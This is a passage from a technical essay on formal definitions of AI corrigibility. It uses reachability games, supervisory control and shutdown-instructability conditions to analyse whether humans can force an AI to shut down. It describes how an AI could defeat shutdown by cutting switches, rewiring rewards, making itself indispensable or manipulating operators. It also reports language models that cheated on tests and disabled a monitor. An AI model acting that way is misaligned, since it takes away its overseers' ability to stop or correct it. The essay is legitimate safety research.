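- The human installs the same policy whatever the agent does. If the correction can depend on the state of the world, it is more likely that some available correction suits the agent. The agent then has less reason to avoid correction but more reason to steer the human towards the one it likes.

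Turner considered the last of these the most important, and added in 2023 that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. The result is best read as a limit on one way of specifying corrigibility, not as a forecast of how trained systems behave. Turner saw a partial solution in attainable utility preservation, whose penalty depends on what would happen by default.

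### Five ranked terms

Nayebi gives a broader impossibility result, in which shutdown is explicitly absorbing. Take any finite decision process in which the agent may not see the full state, and add three things:

1. An action OFF leads to an absorbing state with reward 0 forever.
2. An action REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$, more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
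3. Some states are catastrophic for humans but give the agent positive reward.

Nayebi's proposition is that no single reward stream can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues across all such environments. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, $\bar r$ is 2.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Turning off is worth 0, honest work is worth at most 100, and rewiring is worth 210. The agent therefore rewires its reward if it can. To show that the agent may also cause a catastrophe, Nayebi uses a state with reward $\bar r/2$ that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic state.

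Making OFF an absorbing state adds little to the argument. Nothing follows OFF, so its value is a single number, and any agent that expects positive reward from continuing will not choose it. But the model contains no shutdown request, and an agent that doesn't turn itself off unprompted is behaving as Soares and colleagues wanted. This step shows resistance to shutdown only if OFF represents complying with a human's order.

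Nayebi's answer is to replace the single reward with five terms, from most to least important:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's approval, and −1 for acting without it or turning itself off.
2. Switch access: minus any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs.
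5. The task, with a reward between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ far enough apart that lower terms can't outweigh deference. For example, if $B$ is 1 and the smallest nonzero low-impact penalty is 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then scores at least $10-6-5-1=-2$ and acting without approval scores at most $-10+6+1=-3$, so the agent waits. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also conclude that a shutdown instruction needs strict priority over the task, but they make obeying it infinitely more valuable, so no amount of task reward can make up for evading it. Nayebi can use finite weights because every term is bounded.

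The switch-access term is the closest of the five to a graph property. In the running example, it penalises cutting the switch but not erasing the record, which matches AG EF off. The term also penalises repairing a broken switch, which Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to do. But Nayebi's one-step proof does not need the switch-access term, because the deference term already makes the agent wait and Nayebi assumes that waiting never disables the switch.

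The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. The theorem requires three safety margins to be larger than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can't achieve this when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, and suggests clipping the rewards. But $\gamma$ actually has to be below 1/9, because the margin for low impact is less than $\alpha_4$ and the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$. An agent with such a low discount factor gives little weight to anything beyond its next move. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor $1+1/\gamma+\dots+1/\gamma^{T-1}$ for $T$ rounds, which is over a billion for ten rounds with $\gamma=0.1$.

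### Making refusal free

Rubi Hudson takes almost the opposite approach in *Corrigibility Transformation*. For example, an agent may have to cross a tile where it could receive a shutdown request. By default, it crosses and ignores any request. If we forbid ignoring requests, it takes a detour to press a button that blocks them. If we reward it for shutting down, it keeps going back to the tile until a request arrives.

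Hudson's construction has three steps:

1. Give every action two versions, one that accepts updates to the agent's goal (including shutdown) and one that rejects them at no cost.
2. Estimate how much reward each action would earn under the original goal if the agent rejected updates.
3. Pay the agent that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whichever version it chose, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. The agent cares only about this immediate payment.

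In symbols, for action $a$ with $i=1$ for accepting and $i=0$ for rejecting,

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf 1[i=1],$$

where $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the estimate from the second step. With some made-up values and a bonus of 1, the choice looks like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go direct, accept updates | 4 | 11 |
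| Take the detour, reject updates | 8 | 8 |
| Take the detour, accept updates | 8 | 9 |

Because the agent can refuse a request without penalty, it gains nothing from the detour. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. The agent also has no reason to provoke a request, since the bonus doesn't depend on whether one arrives.

Hudson's main theorem covers every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that guaranteeing its survival through updates would never change which actions are optimal. The agent also performs no worse before the first update request, provided that each action has the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has. This condition would fail if, for example, people treated the agent differently because they knew its goal.

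In a gridworld test with 64 random seeds, shutdown requests arrived 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% to 92% of runs, while agents trained in four other ways did so in fewer than 10%. Hudson also gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them cheating. When told only to pass the tests, the models disabled the monitor 73% of the time if they knew they could. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, although they still cheated in about 92% of cases.

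Both replies mainly change what the agent wants. Nayebi includes a graph property as one term among five, while Hudson changes the graph by adding a way to refuse without penalty, the kind of edge a safety rule would normally delete. Neither makes AG EF off true. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so. In the switch-and-record example, the AI has no task, so it values cutting the switch and waiting equally and may do either. An agent with a task may also disable the switch by accident. If the quickest route to its goal runs through the switch's power cable, the transformed agent will cut the cable, which AG EF off would forbid.

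## Controllability and who can force the outcome

AG EF off guarantees that a path to an off state exists, but the AI may control some of the steps, such as repairing a switch it has cut. An operator needs forced reachability, which is one actor's ability to bring about a state whatever the other actors do.

This property depends on who moves at each node, which a plain state graph doesn't show. The simplest version is a turn-based game, in which each node belongs to one player, who picks the outgoing edge.

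### Working backwards from the off states

Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Reachability Games*, give the standard construction, known as an attractor. Let $W_0$ be the set of off states. Each round adds the nodes from which the human can now force the game into the set:

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_{i+1}=W_i\;&\cup\;\{\text{human nodes with at least one edge into } W_i\}\\
&\cup\;\{\text{AI nodes whose every edge leads into } W_i\}.
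\end{aligned}
$$

The construction stops when a round adds no nodes. From any node in $W_i$, the human can force a shutdown within $i$ steps by always moving to a node that joined in an earlier round. The number of rounds cannot exceed the number of nodes, so the number of steps needed to force a shutdown can't either. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of edges.

We can apply this to the switch-and-record example by having the human and the AI take turns. Node 111H is the starting state with the human to move, and 111A is the same state with the AI to move. Turns don't matter once the AI is off.

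| Node | Moves | Does a path to an off state exist? | Can the human force one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111H | wait → 111A; press → 011 | yes | yes |
| 110H | wait → 110A; press → 010 | yes | yes |
| 111A | wait → 111H; erase → 110H; cut → 101H | yes | no |
| 110A | wait → 110H; cut → 100H | yes | no |
| 101H | wait → 101A; press → 101A | no | no |
| 101A | wait → 101H; erase → 100H | no | no |
| 100H | wait → 100A; press → 100A | no | no |
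| 100A | wait → 100H | no | no |

We start with 011 and 010. The first round adds 111H and 110H, where one press is enough. The next round adds nothing, because 111A and 110A each have a "cut" edge that leads out of the set, so the construction stops. If the AI moves next, shutdown is reachable but the human can't force it.

The AI can avoid shutdown forever from any node outside the set. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the general reason: outside an attractor, the player trying to reach it has no node with an edge into it, and each of the opponent's nodes has at least one edge that stays outside.

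At 111H the human can force a shutdown only by pressing at once. If the human waits even once, the AI moves next and the human can no longer force a shutdown. An operator who relied on this guarantee alone would have to turn the AI off before it did any work. If we delete the "cut" edges, 111A and 110A join the set of states from which the human can force a shutdown in the second round, and the human can wait as long as they like. This holds even though the AI can still erase the record, so forced reachability separates the two destructive actions as we wanted.

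Giving the AI a repair action does not change the set. The AI could then move from 101A to 111H, but it could also wait, and an AI node joins the set only if all of its edges lead into it. AG EX off closed the same loophole by allowing only one step to shutdown. That is too strict here, even with the "cut" edges deleted, because shutdown takes two steps from 111A. Forced reachability does not require us to choose a step limit.

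Suppose the operator instead wants the AI off and the record intact, which is state 011. Even without the "cut" edges, the operator can't force this outcome from 111A, because the AI can erase the record first.

When there are several targets, the human may be able to guarantee reaching some of them without knowing in advance which ones. Bose and colleagues give an example in which one player can guarantee visits to at least two targets but can promise only one of them in advance, because the opponent chooses which others the play visits. An operator who wants a log, a backup and an explanation before shutdown could be in the same position, with the AI deciding which of them to hand over.

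### Possible with everyone's help, or against resistance

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, extends the notation of E and A to games. Writing ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ before a property means that the players in group P have strategies that make it true whatever everyone else does. So ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off means that the human can force the AI to be off at some point. E is the special case ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩, and A is ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩, because a result that holds whatever all the players do must occur on every path.

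"Alternating-time Temporal Logic" calls EF a "collaborative possibility" and the version that names an agent in place of E an "adversarial possibility". Its example is a computer in which several processors share memory. Engineers had used EF to require that a processor could always eventually read and write, but that requirement holds even if the processor gets access only when all the others cooperate. Replacing E with ⟨⟨processor⟩⟩ requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

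The corresponding rule for shutdown is

**AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off**,

which means that the human can force a shutdown from every reachable state. It fails in the turn-based example and holds once we delete the "cut" edges.

The notation can also express part of the requirement that the AI should not cause its own shutdown. In another example by Alur and colleagues, a train asks a controller for permission to enter a crossing, and the controller can ensure either that permission is eventually granted or that it never is. For shutdown, we can likewise require that both ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off and ⟨⟨human⟩⟩G on hold whenever the AI is on. The second condition rules out an AI that can press its own switch, which AG EF off allowed. It is too strict for some purposes, since it also rules out an AI that turns itself off when it has finished a job.

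An AI that tricks the human into pressing still satisfies both conditions. The press is the human's move, and the human had a strategy to keep the AI on by not pressing. Forced reachability concerns what the human could do, so it doesn't cover manipulating what the human chooses to do.

A fairness constraint weakens the adversary by excluding behaviour in which a player ignores some option forever. The train can't normally be sure of getting through the crossing, but it can if a controller that keeps receiving requests must eventually grant one. Similarly, if we assume that an AI with endless chances to repair the switch will eventually repair it, the human can force a shutdown even after a cut. But this is an assumption about the AI's disposition, and the main attraction of a graph property was that it didn't require any such assumption.

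In a turn-based game, either the human can force a shutdown or the AI can prevent it forever. This is no longer true if both move at once. Suppose there are two stop buttons, and at each step the AI can block one while the human presses one. Neither can guarantee success, because each would need to know the other's choice in advance. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an equivalent four-outcome game. A human who picks a button at random gets through half the time, so repeated attempts will almost certainly work, but ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is still false because it requires certainty.

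The same issue arises with a single switch if the human presses it at the same moment the AI disables it. Someone has to specify in the graph which action takes effect, and that choice determines whether the human can force a shutdown from the starting state.

### Steering a system to any state

Control theory has its own word for this kind of power, but "controllability" has two meanings there, and they lead to different rules.

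The older meaning is the ability to steer a system anywhere. *Introduction and definition of controllability* credits the concept to Rudolf Kalman in 1960 and calls a system completely controllable if some input takes it from any initial state to any final state. Consider a system with $n$ variables whose state $x_k$ changes according to

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the input at step $k$. The matrix $A$ describes how the system changes by itself, and $B$ describes what the input does. The system is completely controllable exactly when

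$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,B\;\;AB\;\;\cdots\;\;A^{n-1}B\,]=n.$$

The rank counts the independent directions in which a sequence of inputs can move the state.

For example, let the two variables be the position and velocity of a cart, and let the input be a push that changes the velocity:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad [\,B\;\;AB\,]=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

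The rank is 2, so two pushes can give the cart any position and velocity. From rest at position 0, a push of 5 followed by a push of −5 leaves it at rest at position 5. If the input instead shifts the position directly, then $B$ is $(1,0)^{\mathsf T}$ and so is $AB$, so the rank is 1 and no input can change the velocity.

On a graph, complete controllability means that some path leads from each state to every other. Among reachable states, this is the same as reversibility, so requiring it would forbid too much, including a permanent shutdown. Complete controllability also assumes that one actor chooses every input. If that actor is the AI, the property describes the AI's power over the world, not the operator's power over the AI. Measures of human influence over the AI's policy are closer to what an operator wants.

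Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely controllable and completely observable. AI agents are not linear systems, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but an operator who tests an agent from outside can likewise miss parts of it that don't affect how its outputs depend on its inputs.

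### Supervisors that can only forbid

The other meaning of controllability comes from supervisory control, which deals with systems that move between states through separate events, such as factory machines and communication protocols. Ramadge and Wonham call such a system the plant in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. A supervisor watches the plant's events and can disable some of them. Events it can't disable, such as a machine breaking down, are uncontrollable.

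Let $L$ be the set of event sequences that the plant can produce, $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events, and $K$ the specification, meaning the set of sequences we want to allow. Write $\overline K$ for $K$ together with all beginnings of its sequences. The specification is controllable if

$$\overline K\,\Sigma_u\cap L\subseteq\overline K.$$

If the sequence of events so far is within the specification and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the sequence with that event added must also be within it. A specification fails this test if it relies on blocking an event that nobody can block.

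The designer also marks some states to represent completed tasks. A system is nonblocking if every sequence it can produce can continue to a marked state, which is AG EF "marked" in our notation. If we mark the off states, the nonblocking condition becomes AG EF off and has the same weakness. Ramadge and Wonham describe a machine that can be idle, working or broken. It is nonblocking because a repair can always bring it back to idle, although nothing guarantees that the repair will happen.

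They prove that a supervisor can make a nonblocking plant produce exactly the completed tasks in $K$, without blocking, if and only if $K$ is controllable and contains every completed task that occurs as the beginning of a sequence in $K$. If $K$ isn't controllable, it has a unique largest controllable subset, which may be empty. An operator who follows that subset gives up as little of $K$ as possible.

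In their best-known example, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one that the cat uses. The animals must never meet, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms, which is the reversibility property AG EF start. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves its room, the supervisor locks the mouse in. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor keeps the cat locked in and limits the mouse to three rooms. Because the supervisor cannot close that one door, it has to act before the cat can use it to reach the mouse.

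Suppose the human is the supervisor, the AI is the plant, and the specification allows every sequence without a cut. If the human can disable "cut", perhaps by refusing permission for the tool call, the specification is controllable and the AI can still do everything else. Baheri and Wei's filter on an agent's actions works this way. If the human can't disable "cut", the specification is uncontrollable, because a cut is possible on the first move. Its largest controllable part is then empty, so the human can only prevent a cut by not starting the AI.

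The guarantee fits corrigibility well because it covers everything the plant might do, whether a cut would be an accident or a plan. But a classical supervisor can only forbid events, and the plant determines which of the remaining events occurs. The human may therefore permit "press" without being able to make it happen. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that the name "supervisor" was chosen to distinguish this disabling agent from a controller, which conventionally forces things to happen.

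For an agent that acts only through tool calls, forbidding every call is close to shutting it down. But this doesn't stop anything already under way, such as a script the agent started earlier, and it fails if the agent can bypass the filter that blocks its calls.

### Forcing an event

*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) also lets the supervisor force certain events, which then happen before anything else can. Some of these events can't be prevented. For example, air traffic control can force a plane to land within 15 minutes but can't keep it in the air forever. A pedestrian can both force and prevent a crossing, by hurrying across the street or deciding not to cross.

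A specification is "forcibly-controllable" if at least one of these conditions holds after every allowed sequence $s$:

- No uncontrollable event that is possible next leads outside the specification.
- Some forcible event keeps the sequence within the specification, and the specification allows no non-forcible event after $s$.

The last clause is needed because forcing one event prevents the others, so the specification can't include any of them at that point. Reniers and Cai prove that a supervisor that can both forbid and force events can achieve a specification if and only if the specification has this property. As before, there is a unique least restrictive solution. The older theory can represent forcing too, but only by transforming the plant, which may add states.

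Suppose the human can force "press" but can't disable "cut". The human can then meet the specification, but only by pressing before the AI does anything, because a cut is possible from the start. The AI therefore does no work. Computing the attractor gave the same result.

The human's position improves a lot if the AI needs two moves to disable the switch. For example, the switch could be in a locked cabinet that the AI must open before it can cut anything. The human can then let the AI work and press the switch only if the cabinet opens. Every move from 111A now leads to a node where the human can press the switch, so 111A joins the attractor of the off states even though the graph still contains a cut. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, likewise found that an agent can release software safely only if the release includes a step that the supervisor can still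 refuse after the rollout has begun.

The rule AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off still fails in the cabinet version, because a human who ignores the open cabinet can lose the switch. This rule protects even a careless human, while requiring ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off only at the start protects just those who respond to the warning. Whether the failure is acceptable therefore depends on how reliable the human is.

The warning also helps only if the human can see it. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) studies supervisors that see only some events and control the plant only by forcing events. Emergency shutdown is one of its motivating cases. Such a supervisor must make the same decision after any two histories that look the same to it. If the human can't see the cabinet open, they must either press at once in every case or risk a cut. Tong and Cai also show that this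 setting generally has no single least restrictive solution. Two forcing policies may each be safe but allow different work, with no safe policy that allows all the work either one allows.

Another difficulty with treating an AI as a plant is that the AI might change which events the supervisor can disable or force, for instance by acquiring administrator rights. Reniers and Cai take these events as fixed. The designer can handle such a change by treating "delete a file as a user" and "delete a file as an administrator" as separate events, but only if they have thought of the change in advance.

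### Keeping a system where someone can still stop it

An operator usually wants the AI to keep working and to remain stoppable, so the goal is to stay inside a set of states instead of reaching one. To find the states from which the human can guarantee this, Alur and colleagues start with every state that is acceptable in itself, delete those from which the human can't force the next state to be in the remaining set, and repeat until nothing changes.

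In the cabinet example, let the acceptable nodes be those where the AI is on and the switch is intact, and leave out the record. If the cabinet is open and the AI moves next, it can cut the switch, so we delete that node. If the human moves next instead, they can either press, which turns the AI off, or wait, which leads to the deleted node, so we delete this node too. The AI can open the cabinet at any time, so we also delete the starting nodes, and no nodes remain. The human can always stop the AI but can't guarantee that it both keeps running and stays stoppable.

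Suppose the human can now relock the cabinet. When it is open on the human's turn, relocking it leads back to 111A, so that node stays, and so do both starting nodes. The human can keep the AI running and stoppable as long as they relock the cabinet each time.

In continuous control, the corresponding set is called the viability kernel. It contains every state from which some choice of inputs keeps the system within given limits forever. A state can be safe now and still be outside the kernel. For example, a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second, needs $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no input can prevent the crash. If the AI is determined to cut the switch, state 111A in the original example is also safe for now but outside the kernel.

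Hamilton–Jacobi reachability adds an opponent and measures the remaining margin. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the edge of the safe set, positive inside and negative outside. The controller picks an input $u$, and the opponent, who may react to it, picks a disturbance $d$. The method computes

$$V(x)=\max_u\min_d\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\ell(x(t)),$$

which is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can. The controller can keep the system safe wherever $V(x)$ is at least 0. The name comes from the partial differential equation that $V$ satisfies.

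A plain graph has no such margin, since it doesn't specify how near a state is to an unsafe one. The closest equivalent is the number of moves the AI would need to put shutdown out of reach. On the other hand, the continuous method needs a meaningful distance, and there is no obvious distance between a server with a restart script and one without. It also requires a lot of computation. Programs usually compute $V$ on a grid, and a grid with 100 points for each of six variables has $10^{12}$ points.

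The car example also shows why reaction time matters. If the driver takes one second to react, the car needs 60 metres instead of 40. In the turn-based graph, the human can respond to every move, but a software agent may take many actions before anyone looks. If the AI gets two moves in a row, it can open the cabinet and cut the switch before the human can press it, so the extra step gives no protection. The operator therefore has to count how many moves the AI can make before a human responds, and make sure that disabling the switch takes more moves than that.

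The disturbance $d$ can also cover model errors within known bounds, which appear on a graph as extra edges. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, asked how many extra edges can be added before a supervisor's guarantee fails. For a small factory cell, a language model proposed 18 realistic faults, and the guarantee held with 15 of them added at once. It failed if a part stayed in the storage buffer after an unload command, because the supervisor counted the part as gone and let in another, which overfilled the buffer. An operator who presses a stop switch without checking that the AI has stopped makes the same mistake.

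## The human's power to redirect the agent

Shutdown isn't always a sufficient correction. The forum post *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read* gives the example of an AI that releases a swarm of world-consuming nanobots and then shuts itself down. The AI is off, so AG EF off and forced reachability both hold, but the human has lost control of the future. Operators also often want to change what an AI is doing without stopping it. A more general requirement is that the human can change what the agent will do and keeps this ability.

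### How many policies the human can install

Turner proposed a way to measure this ability. In Turner's model, a human and an AI act in a shared environment, and their actions can change each other's policies as well as the state. The rules for how actions change policies belong to the environment, so neither player controls them. The policy-modification corrigibility of an AI policy $\pi^{AI}_t$ in state $s_t$, by a later time $n$, is

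$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I\big(\pi^{H}_t;\ \pi^{AI}_n \,\big|\, s_t,\ \pi^{AI}_t\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the human's current policy determines the AI's policy at time $n$. The maximum is over probability distributions on $\Pi^{\text{human}}$, the set of policies this human can think of. If each human policy leads to exactly one AI policy, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different AI policies the human can bring about. It resembles empowerment, with the AI's policy in place of the state of the world.

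Suppose the switch in the switch-and-record example is a control terminal. While it is intact, the human can install any policy in the AI. The AI has three actions in 111, two in 110, two in 101 and one in 100, so there are $3\times2\times2\times1=12$ policies. If the AI's current policy in 111 is to wait or erase the record, the human can install any of the 12 policies after the AI's next move, which gives $\log_2 12\approx3.6$ bits. If the policy is to cut, the human can't install any policy after that move, which gives 0 bits.

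This measure ranks the AI's two destructive actions as we wanted. However, it isn't a property of the graph alone, because the graph is the same in all these cases and only the AI's current policy differs.

The figure of 3.6 bits is also too high, because Turner's measure counts trivial changes. An AI that always waits in 111 never gets to 110 or 101, so its policy for those states makes no difference. From 111, the 12 policies produce only five courses of behaviour: wait forever, erase and then wait, erase and then cut, cut and then wait, or cut and then erase. Counting these instead gives 2.3 bits. But only two courses are possible from 110, so erasing the record now takes 1.3 bits from the human, and the measure again fails to separate damage from loss of control.

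Partial interference lowers the score a lot. If the human can either leave the AI's policy alone or install one particular new policy, the score is 1 bit. If the AI blocks half the attempts to install it, the score falls to about 0.32 bits, because an unchanged policy no longer reveals what the human chose.

The score at one moment doesn't guarantee that the human will still be able to correct the AI later. Turner describes a case where the AI disables the terminal just as the human reprograms the AI. The new policy takes effect, but nobody can change it again. An operator who wants lasting control would have to require a minimum score in every reachable state.

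Turner says the measure quantifies one aspect of corrigibility and is not a solution, and warns that it would be unsafe for a smart AI to optimise it. An AI that always adopts the opposite of the policy the human asks for gets the maximum score, because the human's choice still determines the result. An AI that kills the human just before adopting the policy they asked for also gets the maximum score.

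### Futures left open for someone else

*Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read* measures the human's power over the world instead of their power over the AI. Let $F_b(a)$ be the number of futures that person $a$ can reach when AI $b$ exists. The AI maximises a mixture of this number and its own utility $U_b$, which we can write as

$$(1-\lambda)\,U_b+\lambda\,F_b(a).$$

With $\lambda=0$ the AI ignores side effects, and with $\lambda=1$ it cares only about leaving futures open.

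In the post's example, every state can be reached from every other, but each move uses one unit of charge from a battery that nobody can refill. The AI moves first and then shuts down, and the human can use the remaining charge. A simple version could have five places in a row, numbered 0 to 4, and an AI that starts at 0 with four units of charge. The AI's utility is the number of the place where it stops.

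| AI stops at | Charge left | Places the human can reach | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | **3.8** |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | **3.4** | 2.2 |

If $\lambda$ is below 1/3, the AI uses up the whole battery. If $\lambda$ is between 1/3 and 1, the AI stops at place 2, from which the human can still reach everything. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the AI has no reason to prefer place 2 to doing nothing.

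The post acknowledges that scaling the utility has the same effect as changing $\lambda$. If each place is worth ten times as much, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 5/6, and an AI with $\lambda=0.6$ empties the battery. Choosing a safe $\lambda$ therefore requires knowing the AI's utility function.

A more serious problem is that the human in this example can't correct the AI at all. They can't interrupt it or change its destination, yet the AI gets the highest possible score for futures left open if it stops at place 2. The post argues that an AI would not remove its own stop button, because the human could then no longer reach any future in which the AI is off. But it also says that in some toy models the AI probably ignores the button whatever the weight. The switch-and-record example is one such model, if we count what the human can bring about alone once the press has succeeded or failed.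 The human can reach only one state in either case, so an AI that gains anything from staying on will cut the switch for any $\lambda$ below 1.

At $\lambda=1$, the AI may also interfere with the human. A commenter gives the example of someone who wants to glue a vase in place so that it can't fall. Gluing the vase removes all the futures in which it is somewhere else, so the AI has a reason to stop the person.

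### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give conditions under which being able to shut down an AI actually protects the human. In their model, the AI acts, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the AI acts again. Let $H=0$ mean that the human requests shutdown, let $S=0$ mean that the AI and all its subagents shut down, and let $U$ be the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

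- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the AI shuts down. This must hold even in situations where the human would not in fact make the request.
- Vigilance: the AI ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the evidence they have, letting it continue is worse for them on average than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting the AI down would leave the human with an average utility of at least 0.

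The proof that such an AI doesn't make the human worse off divides the situations into two groups. In the first, the human's evidence favours shutdown. A vigilant human requests it and an obedient AI complies, so the human gets exactly the utility of shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutdown on average, so it doesn't matter whether the human requests it. Putting the groups together gives

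$$\mathbb E[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[U_{S=0}]\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $U_{S=0}$ is the utility if the AI shuts down. The second inequality is the caution condition.

Without caution, the AI could make itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a hospital's power supply, so that the human loses 5 units of utility by letting it continue and 10 by shutting it down. A vigilant human lets it run and ends up 5 units below the neutral level.

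Obedience is easy to express on a graph. For a fixed AI policy, we can follow the "press" edge from any state, including states where the human would never press, and see whether the AI turns off. The other two conditions, vigilance and caution, involve the human's utility, and vigilance also depends on the human's evidence and behaviour. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this makes the definition hard to apply, since someone who knew the human's utility function could build an AI to maximise it. They suggest that AI advisers debating a plan could help keep people vigilant, and that penalising side effects could approximate caution.

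Turner suggested that we want corrigible systems because they don't get in our way, whatever we turn out to want. Carey and Everitt call an AI "non-obstructive" if, for each of a range of things the human might have wanted, the human does at least as well with it running as they would by shutting it down. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change in the human's wants and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant.

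An AI can fail this test even if it correctly guesses what its user wants and always shuts down when it should. For example, a chatbot might manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what they really want, and then do the opposite of what they said. A user who simply wanted it to obey would be worse off with it running.

### Corrigibility and benefit are independent

Nayebi uses two examples to prove that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human guarantees the other. In the first, the AI's action is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A corrigible AI tells the truth, waits for approval, and then acts, leaving the human with −2. In the second, the action is worth a small positive amount and shutdown is worth 0. An AI that disables the shutdown switch and acts at once always benefits the human, but it neither defers to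 them nor leaves them able to stop it.

The first example violates both vigilance and caution, though either violation alone would make the human worse off. If shutdown were worth 0, a human who approves everything would still end up with −2. If shutdown is worth −1, even a vigilant human ends up with −1. When both conditions hold, Carey and Everitt's proof applies, and Nayebi uses it to show that an AI with the five ranked terms doesn't make the human worse off.

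A graph property can't guarantee that the human benefits, because what the outcomes are worth to the human can change while the edges stay the same. This doesn't count against defining corrigibility as a graph property, because corrigibility was never meant to ensure that people give good instructions.

### Which changes of mind are legitimate

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Carey and Everitt point out that their conditions prevent an AI from avoiding shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information, but allow other kinds of manipulation if the AI does enough good to make up for them. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

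In the switch-and-record example, a deceived human who never presses and a satisfied one are both in state 111. We can separate them by adding to each state whether the AI has a fault and whether the human believes it has one. A rule on this larger graph could forbid the AI from turning a true belief into a false one. The AI could then warn the human about a fault but couldn't lie about it.

That rule doesn't cover manipulation by true statements, which can omit crucial information, as Nayebi notes. It also doesn't cover changes in what the human wants. Suppose a third fact records whether the human wants the AI off. The AI could change this from yes to no by explaining that a shutdown would lose a day's work, or by flattering the human for an hour. Both actions are edges between the same two states. Adding more facts to the states could separate them, but someone would still have to decide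 which change of mind was legitimate.

Turner suggests a test for manipulation. After a fair argument, people buy shoes in the color they like, whereas manipulation makes everyone buy red ones. Policy-modification corrigibility can detect this kind of manipulation, because the score is 0 if the AI can steer every human policy towards installing the same new AI policy. But an AI could also persuade the human to change the AI's policy only for situations that will never arise. The human would still have many changes to choose from, but none would matter. Turner's answer is to let the human install any policy, so that restricting them to such changes lowers the score.

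Another approach requires the human's values to stay as they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This forbids too much, since even a conversation about the history of philosophy could change someone's values. It also prevents the AI from protecting the human against manipulation by other people.

### Comparing two runs

Soares and colleagues required that an agent not cause the shutdown request. To check this, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently.

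Suppose that on 20% of days the human is worried and presses the off switch whatever the AI does. On 30% of days they are undecided and press only if the AI gives a warning. On the other 50% they are calm and never press. Now suppose the AI gives a warning, the human presses the switch and the AI turns off. If the human was worried, the warning made no difference, but if they were undecided, it caused the press. The path through the graph is the same in both cases. Warnings cause 30 out of every 50 presses that follow them, or 60%.

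Adding probabilities to the graph doesn't settle the question. In this example, the human presses 50% of the time after a warning and 20% of the time without one. The same percentages would result if on 50% of days the human would press only after a warning; on 20%, only without one, because a warning reassures them that the AI is honest; and on the other 30%, not at all. In that case, the warning would have caused every press that followed it. In general, the share of presses after a warning that were caused by the warning could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on facts about the human that are not in the graph.

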